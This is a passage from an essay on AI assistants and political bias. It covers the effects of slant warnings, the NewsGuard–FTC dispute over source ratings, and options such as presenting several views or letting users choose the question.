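Without a warning, 34% of participants completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who read the stronger warning. Those who read the stronger warning also wrote and argued more, and they became a little less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

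DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats that ChatGPT leaned Republican and told Republicans that it leaned Democratic. At least one of the warnings was false, but they worked on both groups, with no significant difference between them. A false label about slant can therefore change how people respond, much as a broken link raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment. Someone could use such labels to make users distrust an accurate assistant, and politicians have already started accusing chatbots of bias.

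The wording of a warning seems to matter. Another group in the same experiment read that AI models can be biased, without being told in which direction, and that the companies try to correct this. The partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this message did. Orchinik and Rand's general warning also didn't accuse any party. A calm statement that answers can be selective is probably a better default than a claim that an assistant is left-wing, unless the evidence for that claim is very good.

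It is unclear how much these warnings would help someone using an ordinary assistant, because the AI in both experiments had instructions to change people's minds. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model with no instructions to argue a side had no detectable influence on people's attitudes after one conversation. If that is typical, a warning has little persuasion to prevent. But these experiments measured opinions, not knowledge of the options. A person could keep the same opinion of a $15 minimum wage and still come to believe that $7.25 and $15 were the only serious proposals.

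### Who benefits if few people read the disclosure

Disclosure can be worthwhile even if most users ignore it. A few people who read closely can tell others what they find, as happened with Grok's prompts, and a company that expects them to look has a reason to be careful. Published rules also make products easier to compare. A school choosing between two assistants could see that one company warns against false balance while the other promises "both sides", and then test whether the answers differ.

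The main argument for telling individual users about the defaults is that it helps them judge how much to rely on an answer. Someone who knows that a summary of the minimum wage debate draws on American bills can use it for the American debate and look elsewhere for the rest. People already accept this kind of disclosure from newspapers, which label columns "opinion" without claiming that the label makes them fair.

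However, the Reuters Institute found that most people who use chatbots for news don't regularly click through to the original sources, so a longer explanation would probably get even less attention. If every answer carried the same warning, users would soon learn to skip it. The warnings in the experiments were new to the participants, and nobody knows whether the effect would last if people saw them repeatedly.

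A company that has told users about a slant may also feel less need to correct it. The US order comes close to accepting this in procurement, since it allows partisan judgements that the user can readily see. Users who never read the disclosure would still get the slanted answer. When a company can fix a known fault, such as citing an ammunition shop on liberals' views of guns, doing so is better than labelling it.

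Labels can also make unlabelled items seem more credible. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand found that when only some false headlines carried a warning, people rated the unmarked ones as more accurate than they did when there were no warnings. An assistant that labelled the partisan sites it recognised could likewise make a new lookalike site seem safer than if it used no labels.

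### The dispute over who rates the sources

Scoring each source also requires a rater whom users trust, and the best-known rater, NewsGuard, is in a court dispute with the US government. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026 after the agency demanded its records for an investigation into whether advertisers had illegally boycotted conservative websites. Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026) reports NewsGuard's claim that the investigation was retaliation for free speech. The FTC accuses NewsGuard of trying to suppress conservative speech, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

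In April the FTC (2026) and a group of states took action against the largest advertising agencies, which they accused of collusion. The FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard because of the resulting settlement. NewsGuard still wanted a court order against the FTC, but a federal judge refused to grant one for the time being. NewsGuard's lawyer told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge thought the company hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm.

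NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued the case before three judges on 6 October 2026. NewsGuard also wants the court to stop the FTC from enforcing a condition that the agency attached to the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and IPG, because it believes the condition keeps the merged company from using NewsGuard's ratings (MediaPost, *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition*, 2026). The judges asked the lawyer what harm the FTC had done (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). They don't appear to have ruled yet.

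NewsGuard has some reason to be confident about the free speech argument. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* describes a similar case in which Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, won a temporary order against an FTC demand because the judge found signs of retaliation. But a win for NewsGuard would only limit what the government can do to a rater. Neither a win nor a loss would show whether the ratings are fair to conservative outlets. The FTC's case is about advertising money, which has little to do with whether a score helps someone reading an answer about the minimum wage.

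NewsGuard's commercial interest in its ratings has also grown. It now runs a chatbot that answers only from sources NewsGuard considers generally reliable. NewsGuard says that about 12,000 of the more than 36,000 news sources it has rated qualify. Users know this rule, which is more than they know about ChatGPT's sources, but they have to accept NewsGuard's judgement about every outlet.

An AI company could avoid part of this dispute by showing facts about a source instead of a score. A conservative and a liberal might never agree that a site deserves 60 out of 100, but they can both check that One Nation owns the Alaska Navigator. This still involves some judgement, because calling One Nation "aligned with the Republicans" describes its politics as well as its ownership. A company would have to apply such descriptions to left-leaning publishers just as readily. Even so, this approach would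 be easier to defend to a hostile regulator than a single number.

### Showing several views or letting users choose

An assistant could give several answers instead of explaining how it arrived at one. On the minimum wage, it could set out the arguments for $25, for $15, for keeping $7.25 and for leaving the decision to local policymakers, and name someone who holds each view. Wahl.Chat did something similar with German party manifestos. Readers would see the range of views and wouldn't need a note about it.

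Presenting several views would represent more of the public than presenting one, but not everyone, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues found when they combined eight models' answers. Someone also has to decide how many views to include and in what order. On questions of fact, the method could easily create false balance. For example, listing four positions on vaccines and autism would make the science look divided. The method works best on questions of value, after the assistant has given everyone the same evidence.

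Letting users choose a perspective or a set of sources respects their disagreement about where the middle is, but it could also expose them to fewer opposing views. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) found that people's searches were more one-sided with a conversational AI than with ordinary web search, and that an AI that shared their opinions made this worse. A conservative who picked a conservative assistant and a liberal who picked a liberal one might never find out that the other's assistant cited a different survey of economists.

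Letting users choose which question to explore would carry less of this risk than letting them choose a political perspective. Before answering a query about a $15 minimum wage, the assistant could ask whether the user wants to know about its effect on jobs, its fairness or who should set it. Someone who had thought only about the amount would then see that local control was a possibility, without having to say whether they were a Democrat or a Republican. Asking every time would be irritating, so an assistant would need to do it only when the choice would substantially change the answer. A Google search summary would have no obvious place for such a question, because it appears before the user has asked for any conversation.
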